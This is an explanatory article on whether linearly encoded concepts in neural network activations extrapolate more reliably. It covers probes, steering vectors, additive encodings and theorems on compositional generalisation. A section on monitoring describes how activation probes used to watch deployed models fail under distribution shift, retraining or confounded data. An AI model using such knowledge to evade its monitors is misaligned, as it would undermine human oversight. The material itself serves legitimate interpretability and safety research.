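# Do linearly encoded concepts extrapolate more reliably than nonlinearly encoded ones?

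## Encodings, probes and the kinds of extrapolation in question

A neural network works in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, from its input. A language model computes one such list per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text it receives. Researchers look for information about the input in a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. They often find that some weighted sum of the numbers is high when a concept is present and low when it is absent. Many of them expect a concept stored this way to remain readable on inputs quite unlike the ones they studied. Some mathematics supports this expectation, but the experimental results are mixed.

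### Activations and directions

An activation made of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is in the hundreds or thousands. A *direction* is a vector w in the same space. The score w · x is the sum of each number in an activation x multiplied by the matching number in w, and it measures how far x lies along w. If w has length one, this score is exactly the *projection* of x onto w. If w is a good direction for "this sentence is about dogs", sentences about dogs score higher than sentences about tax law.

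The idea that networks store concepts as directions goes back to word vectors, where, as Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised it for neural networks at large as the *linear representation hypothesis*. On their definition each concept has its own vector, and the activation is a sum:

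x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the input and aᵢ is its vector. The hypothesis requires only the step from concepts to activation to be linear. Detecting whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, may still take a lot of nonlinear computation. If the sum holds for every input, a concept shifts the activation by the same vector wherever it appears. The argument that linear encodings extrapolate rests on this property.

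*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a single good example confirms it however many other features turn out not to be linear. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. This is a sensible rule, and it suggests that a direction found on one dataset may not work on another.

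### Linearly decodable and additive

Researchers use "linear" for properties that differ in strength. A concept is *linearly decodable* if some linear classifier or regression recovers it from the activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the condition as |b · x − z| < ε, meaning that for every input in some set S, the dot product of a fixed vector b with the activations x is within a small error ε of the concept's true value z. An *additive encoding* is one that obeys the sum above.

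Whether a concept is linearly decodable can depend heavily on the set S. Suppose a concept has a numerical value t, which the network stores in one coordinate as sin t. For values between −0.5 and 0.5, the sine is almost a straight line, and a probe that outputs the coordinate itself is off by at most about 0.02. At t = 3, the same probe outputs 0.14. The concept is linearly decodable on the narrow range even though the encoding is curved. Decodability on one set of inputs therefore does not guarantee decodability outside it, whereas an additive encoding, if the network really has one, constrains the activation for all inputs.

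*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three notions of linearity, from weakest to strongest. Suppose the only change to a photograph is that a clean room becomes dirty. Linear separability requires only that a flat boundary divide clean from dirty. Directional linearity requires that the change always move the activation along the same line, though perhaps further for a kitchen than for a carpet. Additive linearity requires the same displacement every time, in both length and direction.

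Additive encoding is the stricter requirement on the network, but it does not guarantee that a linear probe will work well. A network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them vectors that overlap slightly, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*. A linear probe for concept i then picks up a little of every other active concept j, in the amount zⱼ(b · aⱼ). Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k of m concepts are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions that grows as k log(m/k). Linear probes need roughly k² in place of k, up to logarithmic factors. A network can therefore encode its concepts exactly additively, but in too few dimensions for linear probes to recover them, even though a nonlinear decoder could.

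### Two ways to be nonlinear

An encoding is nonlinear when the concept's effect on the activation bends with the concept's value or depends on other concepts.

When an encoding bends, the activations for a concept's values lie on a curve or curved surface, which researchers call a *manifold*. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle. They point out that the circle lies in a flat plane, so the encoding is in one sense still linear but has two dimensions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reserve "linear" for representations that combine by addition and grow by scaling, a definition that some circles can satisfy. Whichever definition is used, no single vector takes every weekday to the next, so adding the step from Monday to Tuesday to Friday's activation will not give Saturday's.

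Dependence on other concepts is easier to miss. Researchers trained a small language model on move records from Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, then tried to recover the board from the model's activations. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues, which suggested a nonlinear encoding. Probes that classified the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other. But a black piece is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the direction for "black" reverses every turn, and a linear probe fitted to all turns together averages out the opposing directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses the case to warn that nonlinearity is hard to establish,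 since a linear probe may perform poorly only because the researcher has named the wrong concept.

Sonthalia and colleagues found a milder form in vision models, which they call *fragmented linearity*. The models had a consistent direction from two to three within pictures of handwritten digits and another within pictures of raised fingers, but in many models the two directions had little in common.

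### Making a probe and a steering vector

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. They run labelled examples through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels. For a long text, they have to combine the probe's scores across many tokens, most simply by averaging them.

The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, w = μ₊ − μ₋, as its direction. Logistic regression instead fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w · x + b) matches the labels as closely as possible, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both are linear probes, but they can give different directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case where a second feature's vector overlaps with the truth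 vector. Logistic regression then gives a direction tilted away from the truth vector, which cancels the interference. The difference of means does not tilt, provided the second feature varies independently of truth. The tilt can improve accuracy on data like the training data, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help on other data, where the second feature may behave differently.

A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), between the activation and the score. The simplest version computes w · ReLU(Ax), where A is a matrix of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can represent both curved and straight boundaries.

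A *steering vector* changes the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength, and the remaining layers then run on the result. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) sorts the existing methods for finding v into four groups: taking a difference of means, using the weights of a linear probe, applying *principal component analysis* (which finds the directions of greatest variation without labels), and training the vector directly. Adding the same v to every activation assumes that the concept has the same effect everywhere, which is the additive assumption again.

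Studies usually grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a truth direction on affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The direction's AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones such as "The Sun is not a planet", so a false negated statement outscored a true one about 92% of the time. The direction still carried plenty of information about the truth of negated statements, but with the sign reversed.

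AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether a monitor's alarm threshold still works when the scores shift. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 4, the monitor raises an alarm above 3, and a change in the inputs adds 5 to every score. The AUROC stays the same, but every input now triggers the alarm.

### Five kinds of extrapolation

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a probe and the data the probe is applied to. *Extrapolation* means that the probe behaves correctly despite such a shift. The term "extrapolation" covers at least five situations.

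- Unseen combinations of known concepts: a classifier learns from clean kitchens, dirty kitchens and clean carpets, and then has to judge a dirty carpet. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) takes up this shift.
- A new subject domain: a truth probe learns from statements about which country a city is in, and its user applies it to Spanish vocabulary or to comparisons of numbers, two of the topics for which Marks and Tegmark built datasets.
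- Values beyond the training range: a regression learns to recover release dates from the activations for books published before 1950, and then meets a book from 2005.
- A new conversational context: Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction for factual answers to questions asked with no conversation before them, and then tested it after the user had declared an "opposite day".
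- A retrained model: Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on a base model and applied it unchanged to successors that developers had made by further training.

The additive formula makes direct predictions about new combinations and new values, because both involve adding the same vectors, only in different combinations or amounts. It describes a single fixed network, so it predicts nothing about a retrained one, in which every vector may have changed. A conversation doesn't change the network's weights, but the activation for a question depends on all the text before it. The formula therefore helps only if the strength of "factual" still tracks the facts after, for example, twenty turns of role-play.

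New domains also introduce the problem of *confounds*, features that accompany the concept in the training data but not elsewhere. In "Beijing is in China", the two names are associated and the statement is true. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the names associated. A probe that had learned association between names instead of truth would classify affirmative sentences correctly and get negated ones backwards, much as Vicidomini's direction did. The same results could occur if the network encoded truth along different directions in affirmative and negated sentences, so we can't tell from a failed transfer alone which of the two happened.

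### Three claims in one question

Whether linearly encoded concepts extrapolate more reliably can mean three different things, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Claim | What a test has to compare | What it has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| About the model: a network generalises better when it encodes a concept linearly | Networks that encode the same concept differently | The network's own answers on new inputs |
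| About the encoding: a probe or steering vector transfers better when its concept has a linear encoding | Concepts or networks with different encodings, under one kind of probe or vector | The probe's accuracy, or the vector's effect, on new inputs |
| About the probe: a linear probe transfers better than a nonlinear one | Linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations | Each probe's accuracy on new inputs |

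A working linear probe is weak evidence of a linear encoding, but people easily mistake it for proof and so confuse these claims. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They passed points from a flat square, each with two coordinates, through a fixed set of random cosine functions and fed the results to two copies of a small network. One copy kept its random initial weights. They trained the other to make the coordinates recoverable, with a penalty on large weights. Linear regression recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both, once the random network had about a hundred units. But the trained network had mapped the square to a flat sheet, while the random one had bent it into a saddle. When they ran the regression the other way, predicting activations from coordinates, the coordinates accounted for about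 99% of the variation in the trained network and about 20% in the random one.

So a linear probe can succeed on a curved encoding. An MLP probe can also recover the coordinates from the flat sheet, since an MLP can represent a linear function. If the linear probe held up better than the MLP on points outside the original square, that would be evidence about the probes, but it would not show whether the flat encoding was better than the curved one. It would be even weaker evidence about the model, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and may handle a curve well, and because the model may encode a concept additively without using it.

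### Why the answer matters for monitoring

Monitoring a model through its activations depends on extrapolation. Probes are inexpensive to run because they use activations the model already computes, whereas checking every request with a second language model can double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitors Google runs on its Gemini models. It also reports that probes are fragile under distribution shift, and that existing designs failed under a shift as ordinary as longer prompts. Model upgrades add a recurring expense because probes normally need retraining with each one (Alpman, 2026, *Train Once, Transfer Where?*).

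The operator's best choice of monitor depends on which claim is true. If linear probes transfer better whatever the encoding, the operator should use linear probes. If transfer depends on the encoding, the operator has to measure how the model encodes a concept before trusting any probe for it, and may do better to monitor a different concept, as in the Othello work, which replaced "black" with "mine". If only the claim about the model holds, it describes how networks generalise but gives the operator no reason to prefer one monitor over another. A wrong choice is hard to notice, because a probe that has stopped tracking its concept still returns scores, and the operator seldom has labels for the new inputs to check them against.

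## The mathematical case that linear encodings extrapolate

The argument that additive encodings extrapolate dates from the 1980s, when it was used to explain how a network that had learned one fact could predict another. Researchers proved parts of it in 2025 and 2026. Their theorems hold under conditions that the informal argument leaves out, and those conditions matter to anyone who trains a probe.

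### From shared patterns to shared directions

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart compared two ways for a network to store things. A *local* representation gives each thing its own unit, while a *distributed* representation stores each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns.

Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. This doesn't happen with a local representation, because the gorilla unit's connections stay the same. Suppose the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. It should now treat the taste as specific to chimpanzees, but Hinton and colleagues point out that similarity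 between the patterns is not enough for this. The patterns need one part that is identical for all apes and another that distinguishes them. Learning the later facts then removes the association with onions from the shared part and leaves it on the part specific to chimpanzees.

This encoding is already additive, because the activation for a chimpanzee is a vector for "ape" plus a vector for "chimpanzee in particular". Suppose all such vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and learning adds the chimpanzee's activation to the weights of a unit for "likes onions". The unit's output then rises by 2 for chimpanzees, by 1 for gorillas and by 0 for an animal that shares neither vector. It rises for gorillas only because their activation also contains the "ape" vector. If every animal's activation were at right angles to all the others, memories would not interfere with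 one another, but the network would not generalise either.

Elhage and colleagues applied the idea to directions in activation space. They argue that a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded concept in a single step, whereas reading a nonlinear encoding takes several layers. They add that separate directions may allow *non-local* generalisation, a point they credit to Yoshua Bengio. A network that has learned something about red from red squares could then apply it to red triangles, even if no training example looked much like a red triangle. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. They also leave open whether models can use nonlinear encodings effectively.

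The term "distributed" covers two properties, however, and only one of them helps with extrapolation. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates them with an example from neuroscience. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. A code can give each coloured shape its own neuron, which takes sixteen neurons. It can use four neurons for colour and four for shape, and switch on one of each, which takes eight. Or it can number the sixteen coloured shapes in binary, which takes four. The eight-neuron code uses what Olah calls *composition*, and the four-neuron code uses *superposition*. Composition helps a network generalise and superposition increases its capacity, but using more of the space for one leaves less for the other. With m binary neurons, a network can store only m features that combine freely, but a number of items exponential in m if no two items occur together.

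The sixteen-neuron code shows that a linear probe can fail to extrapolate even when a concept is perfectly detectable by a linear probe. A probe can detect red by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although, as Olah remarks, it would be odd to say that the code has a feature for red. But if the training data contain no red triangles, the red-triangle neuron never fires during training, so the probe does not learn to put weight on it.

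### The argument in steps

With the additive formula, the argument takes three steps.

1. Later layers read by weighted sums. A unit computes w · x + b from the activation x, usually followed by a nonlinear function, so whatever it picks up about a concept passes through that sum. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum.
2. In an additive encoding the sum splits into one term per concept, w · x + b = z₁(w · a₁) + … + zₘ(w · aₘ) + b. Switching concept i on (from strength 0 to 1) changes the score by w · aᵢ, whatever else is present.
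3. If the training examples therefore settle how much each concept contributes, the score is also right for combinations that never occurred in training.

The reader in these steps can be a later layer of the model or a researcher's probe, so the argument supports both the claim about the model and the claim about the encoding. It does not compare linear probes with nonlinear ones. Its weak point is the condition that follows "if" in the last step.

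### Three corners and a fourth

Let two concepts, A and B, each take the value −1 or 1. A network encodes A as the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation (x, y) and B as the second. The four combinations are the corners of a square, and the encoding is additive. Suppose we train a probe for A on three corners, leaving out (1, 1). A *maximum-margin* probe puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The examples with A = −1 are at (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the only one with A = 1 is at (1, −1), so the boundary is the line x = 0. The missing corner is on the A = 1 side of this line, so the probe classifies it correctly.

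Even here the result depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Additivity makes the fourth corner predictable from the other three, but a linear probe that fits those three can still misclassify the fourth. For example, the line x − y = 1 also separates the three training corners, but it puts (1, 1) on the wrong side.

Suppose the activation for the fourth combination lies at (−0.5, 1) instead. A is still linearly decodable, because the line x = −0.75 separates all four points by their value of A. But the probe trained on the other three points still has its boundary at x = 0, so it misclassifies the fourth. The encoding is also directionally linear, since changing A from −1 to 1 always moves the activation straight to the right, although by 2 when B = −1 and by only 0.5 when B = 1. Neither linear decodability nor directional linearity is therefore enough for extrapolation.

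The probe fails in this case because its threshold is wrong. Its scores for the four points are −1, −1, 1 and −0.5, so both points with A = 1 still outscore both points with A = −1, and the AUROC is 1. If the fourth point is instead at (−1.5, 3), the ranking fails too, because that point scores below both points with A = −1, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. A is still linearly decodable, since the line x + 0.5y = −0.25 separates the two classes, but no one could have found that line from the three corners.

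Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) report in *Beyond Decodability* that vision models trained from scratch often learn features that are linearly decodable but lack additive structure.

### Recovering every combination from a few

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) show in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that when two concepts with n values each are encoded additively, two combinations per value are enough to construct a linear classifier that is correct on all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations.

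The proof is constructive. The observed combinations form a ring: red appears with square and circle, green with circle and triangle, and so on until the last colour appears with the last shape and the square. For each observed combination, the researcher averages the activations to cancel out variation in position, background and other factors. Each average equals one colour vector plus one shape vector, which gives 20 equations for 20 unknown vectors. The researcher solves these for every colour and shape vector, then adds one of each to predict the activations for each of the 80 missing combinations. The classifier then separates the colour part of an activation from its shape part. This last step requires the vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions together, or 19 in the example. Uselis and colleagues note that this condition can fail as the number of values grows.

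The published proof mistakenly treats the 2n equations as independent. One is redundant, because adding any vector to all the colour vectors and subtracting it from all the shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged. The result still holds because this shift also cancels in the predicted combinations.

Which combinations appear in the training data matters more than how many. Suppose half the colours occur only with half the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes. Each value can still appear in two or more combinations, but the equations don't determine the offset between the two groups, so we can't predict the activation for a colour from one group with a shape from the other, even though the encoding is perfectly additive.

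Another limit of this result is that researchers seldom solve for the vectors. They train a probe by gradient descent, which on separable data tends toward the maximum-margin boundary. If B shifts the activation in the square example by (−1.5, 2) instead of (0, 2), the four activations become (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−2.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1). The encoding is still additive, because A always adds (2, 0). Yet a maximum-margin probe for A trained on the first three points again has its boundary at x = 0, and again gets (−0.5, 1) wrong. Solving for the vectors would instead give the line 4x + 3y = −3, which is parallel to B's shift and classifies all four points correctly. The trained probe fails because B's vector points partly in the opposite direction to A's. So for ordinary probes, the encoding must be additive and the vectors of different concepts must also be *orthogonal*, or at right angles.

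### The converse theorem

A year later, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same three researchers asked what the encoding must look like if probes do extrapolate to new combinations. Their theorem covers k concepts with two values each, which gives 2ᵏ combinations, and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The theorem has three requirements.

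- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some region of activation space makes the readout report that combination.
- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout classifies all 2ᵏ combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Divisibility follows from transferability, and it requires the network to have at least k dimensions for k concepts. For example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. A network that holds its concepts in superposition, with more concepts than dimensions, therefore cannot meet the requirements for all of them at once.

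The theorem allows two kinds of training set. The small kind has 1 + k combinations: an anchor and k neighbours that each differ from it in a single concept. The large kind is any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. For ten concepts, the small kind has 11 of the 1,024 combinations and the large kind has 513. For each concept, a large set always contains two combinations that differ only in that concept. This is because all the combinations together form 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so a set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 must contain both halves of at least one.

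If all three requirements hold, the encoding must be additive, and the shifts that different concepts cause must be orthogonal. Conversely, if the encoding is additive and orthogonal, every permitted training set produces the same, fully correct probe.

The proof relies on the geometry of the maximum-margin boundary. In a training set made up of an anchor and its neighbours, exactly one neighbour has the opposite value from all the other points on any given concept. A maximum-margin probe for that concept, suitably scaled, gives scores of exactly 1 and −1 to the points closest to the boundary on each side, and a point that is alone on its side must be the closest. Every combination is the lone point in some training set, and by stability the probe is the same for all of these sets. So every combination scores exactly 1 or −1, regardless of its other concepts.

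The weights of such a probe point along the shortest line between the two classes. Comparing the training set anchored at one combination with the set anchored at its neighbour shows that this line runs between those two combinations. Flipping the concept therefore moves the activation by the same vector whichever combination it starts from, which is additivity. The flip also leaves the scores for every other concept unchanged, which is possible only if its vector is at right angles to the other concepts' vectors.

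### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, because the theorem depends heavily on exact stability. With two concepts, any three corners of the square make a permitted training set of either kind, so every case can be checked by hand. The table does this for probes of concept A, with three positions for the activation where A and B are both 1.

| Fourth activation | Additive? | Correct on the omitted corner | Same boundary each time? |
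|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | 4 of 4 training sets | Yes |
| (0.5, 1) | No | 4 of 4 training sets | No |
| (−0.5, 1) | No | 2 of 4 training sets | No |

In the middle row, every probe for A and B extrapolates correctly even though the encoding is not additive. The encoding violates only the stability requirement, since the boundary for A moves from x = 0 to x = −0.25 when a different corner is missing. For probes to classify new combinations correctly, the encoding therefore only needs to be close enough to additive that the errors leave each point on the correct side of the boundary.

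Uselis, Dittadi and Oh call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. They argue that without it, boundaries may pass arbitrarily close to the data and shift with every retraining. Stability is reasonable to want from a monitor, since a probe is risky if its boundary depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. But the theorem covers only the ideal case and doesn't quantify how badly extrapolation suffers when an encoding falls somewhat short of it. The researchers also constructed encodings in which linear classifiers are perfect on all combinations, yet a sum of one vector per concept accounts for as little as 32% of the variation in the activations. In vision models, they found the additive structure only partly present.

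A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only linear readouts. In the board-game network that encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours", let a be the piece's colour and b the player to move, each −1 or 1, and let the activation be (ab, b). No linear probe can recover the colour from this activation, because the two black points lie at opposite corners of a square and the two white points at the other two. Multiplying the coordinates does recover it, since ab · b = a. A researcher who knew to multiply could learn which sign means black from a single example and then be right on the other three combinations. The theorem therefore does not show that a nonlinear encoding must fail to extrapolate when the readout matches it.

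Restricting the readout is reasonable, because a sufficiently flexible one can memorise any code that gives each combination a distinct activation, and every encoding would then count as good. Most classifiers also end in a linear layer, so the theorem constrains their activations just before the output. It doesn't constrain activations in earlier layers, which later layers process nonlinearly. The theorem also assumes a fixed network and varies the readout's training data, whereas developers usually train a network once, on one dataset. It therefore mainly supports the claim about the encoding, that probes transfer better when concepts are additive, and only indirectly supports the claim that models do too.

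### How ReLU networks extrapolate

An MLP probe is a small neural network, so its behaviour on unfamiliar activations depends on how such networks extrapolate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this for ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so the function eventually becomes linear along any fixed direction.

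That alone does not establish how far one has to travel. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer network, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the error at distance t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions straightened out almost immediately beyond the training data, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of their variation.

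Such a network can therefore extrapolate only targets that are nearly straight along rays from the origin. The networks failed outside the training range on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which has creases but is straight along every ray. They did well on linear targets across many settings, provided the training data met one important condition.

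To extrapolate correctly, the network needs training data that cover all directions. Xu and colleagues proved that the idealised network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training distribution includes a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through. A linear model needs only as many linearly independent examples as there are dimensions. In one dimension, for example, x and ReLU(x) agree for every positive x, so training data with only positive values cannot distinguish them. This is a problem for an MLP, which can represent both functions, but not for a linear model, which can represent only x. When Xu and colleagues restricted some coordinates of the training data to one sign, or held one constant, the extrapolation error grew sharply. They connect this to confounds, such as every camel in the training images standing in a desert, which leave some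 directions missing from the data.

This gives linear probes an advantage over MLP probes when the encoding is additive and a linear readout is correct. An MLP probe can learn the same readout, but it needs more varied data to extend it correctly. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and labelled prompts on a few topics are unlikely to cover every direction. Often there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the data do not determine even a linear probe's weights. The training rule then determines which of the weights that fit the data the probe ends up with, as the maximum margin rule did with the three corners. The theorem also suggests that an additive encoding should help MLP probes too, because linear functions are the ones that MLPs can extend.

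When the encoding is curved, both linear and nonlinear probes go wrong outside the training range, and the linear probe may do worse. Suppose a network stores a quantity as its square, so that a probe has to take a square root, and the training activations are spread evenly from 0 to 100. At an activation of 400, the right answer is 20. A least-squares line fitted to the training range gives about 35. An MLP that matches the square root up to 100 and then continues in a straight line at the slope it had there gives 25. The MLP is closer because it is flexible enough to follow the curve within the training range, so it extrapolates with a more accurate slope.

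Xu and colleagues found that networks can extrapolate nonlinear tasks when the designer builds the necessary nonlinearity into the architecture or the inputs, leaving only a linear function to learn. Similarly, a probe that took the square root first would need to learn only a single multiplication here, and it would return 20. But to build that probe, the researcher would have to know that the curve is still a square at 400, where there are no labelled examples to check.

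## Where the mathematical case fails

The argument for additive encodings fails when the training examples don't determine how much each concept contributes to a probe's score, which is often the case even when the concept has its own fixed direction. The argument also requires linear encodings, although curved ones can extrapolate to new combinations too. Finally, it doesn't account for which quantity the probe is meant to recover, and an encoding that works for one quantity may be useless for another.

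### A feature that never varies in training

In a 2024 post, Sam Marks described a way for linear probes to fail that doesn't involve curvature. It concerns the *exclusive or* (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If a network encodes the two features along separate directions, their four combinations form the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the "both" corner from the other three, so a linear probe can detect "both" without further computation by the network. The XOR is true at two opposite corners, which no straight line can separate from the other two, so a linear probe can't detect it, as in the board-game example. For a linear probe to detect the XOR, the network has to compute it and store it along another direction.

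Marks doubted that language models would do this for XORs with no apparent use, and ran a test. The data were statements about which country a city is in and their negations, half preceded by "Alice:" and half by "Bob:". Linear probes on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B identified, with near-perfect accuracy, the statements that either began with "Alice" or contained *not*, but not both. Every other pair of features that Marks tried gave a similar result.

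Let a be the concept a researcher wants to detect and b an unrelated feature, each equal to 1 or −1. The product ab is −1 when exactly one of them is present, so it encodes their XOR. Let the activation be (a, c·ab), where c is the strength of the XOR relative to a. The probe (1, 0) then gives the correct value of a for every input.

Now suppose that b = 1 throughout the training data, perhaps because every training sentence is about geography. Then ab equals a, and every training activation is (a, ca). Any weights with w₁ + c·w₂ = 1 return exactly a. Training methods that penalise large weights favour the shortest such vector:

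w = (1, c) / (1 + c²)

When b = −1, the activation is (a, −ca), and the same probe gives

w · x = a(1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

For c = 0.5 the score is 0.6a, so the probe still gets the sign right, but by a smaller margin. For c = 1 the score is zero whatever a is. For c = 2 it is −0.6a, and the probe is wrong on every input. A maximum-margin probe and a difference of means both point along the same w, so switching to either doesn't help.

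The theorem of Uselis, Dittadi and Oh still holds here. If we count a and ab as the two concepts, the encoding is additive and orthogonal, but the training data contain only two of the four combinations, and the theorem requires three. Adding examples with b = −1 fixes this. A probe that fits noiseless data exactly needs only one such example, because it adds the equation w₁ − c·w₂ = 1, which forces w = (1, 0). The difference of means needs far more. If b = −1 in a fraction p of the examples, independently of a, its direction is (1, c(1 − 2p)). With c = 2, it predicts the wrong sign of a on the b = −1 examples whenever p is below 37.5%.

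### Basic and derived features

Marks pointed out that if XORs were as strong as the features they combine (c = 1), a change in any unrelated feature would reduce a probe's accuracy to chance. Real probes often do much better. In the same experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, although transfer from plain statements to negated ones was worse.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whose earlier comments had prompted the test, replied that models should encode basic features more strongly than derived ones such as XORs. A derived feature may be a by-product of other computations that interfere with one another, or it may be useful too rarely for training to strengthen it. Marks's data fit this account. Negation varied along the first principal component of the activations and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth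 onwards. In a similar test on a different model, another reader decoded each feature with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found the same asymmetry in a network small enough to analyse by hand. Newgas trained the network, with three of its 100 inputs on at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were on. For any pair, the neurons fell into four classes according to their weights on the two inputs. One weighted sum over these classes recovers a single input, and another recovers the XOR, although Newgas did not train the network to compute it. The largest weight in the sum is 4 for the single input but about 13 for the XOR. In the notation above, reading ab alone takes a weight of 1/c, so the need for large weights corresponds to a small c. A penalty on large weights therefore usually favours the basic feature, though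 Newgas notes that one common penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, sometimes favours the XOR instead.

Many weak derived features can still combine to make a probe fail. Suppose ten unrelated features are constant in training, and the network encodes the XOR of each with *a* at strength *c* = 0.5. If *k* of the ten then change, the minimum-norm probe's score is *a*(1 − *k*/7). One change reduces the score by a seventh, seven reduce it to zero, and more than seven reverse its sign. This would explain why, as Marks was puzzled to find, probes get steadily worse as the new data differ more from the training data, instead of failing at the first difference.

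Shah saw the problem as a familiar kind of spurious correlation, between a and ab in the training data. Marks agreed that it could be described that way but thought it was harder to fix. A researcher can balance a dataset for a few known confounds, but not for every feature that might combine with the concept, and has no reason to suspect b, which is constant and so uncorrelated with a. Both points seem right. The amount of damage depends on c, which linear decodability of a does not limit. Shah also remarked that computing XORs with "not" might be useful to a model, since negation reverses a sentence's truth. Such an XOR could be strong, which would be consistent with truth probes giving inverted results on negated sentences.

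### Curved encodings that still combine

The argument for extrapolation splits a probe's score into one term per concept. For new combinations, it doesn't matter whether each term is a straight-line function of the concept's value. If f(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y), then

f(x′, y′) = f(x′, y) + f(x, y′) − f(x, y)

however irregular f₁ and f₂ are, so three observed combinations determine the fourth.

In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2023) turned this observation into a guarantee for learning from data. They proved that models of the form f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ is any function of its own feature or group of features, can extrapolate to new joint distributions. The guarantee has two main conditions. Each feature's own distribution must be nearly the same in training and in use, although the features may occur together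 in quite different ways. The covariance of the features must also be well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is close to a weighted sum of the others. If y always equals x in training, for example, then x² and y² fit the data equally well but disagree at x = 1, y = 3. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised, and note that without some such assumption even a two-layer network has no guarantee outside its training data.

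When features take a limited number of values, the additive case reduces to linear algebra. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives every value of every feature its own coordinate, equal to 1 if the feature has that value and 0 otherwise. Any additive function is linear in these coordinates, even if it was curved in the original ones. For m features with d values each, a random sample whose size grows as md + d log d is enough to predict all dᵐ combinations. With six features of ten values each, the sample needed is some constant times 83, and there are a million combinations. For two features, Dong and Ma's condition is that a certain graph is connected. Each value of either feature is a point in the graph, and a line joins two values if they occur together in training. The graph is connected if the lines give a path from any value to any other. The colours and shapes that occurred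 only within two separate groups did not meet this condition.

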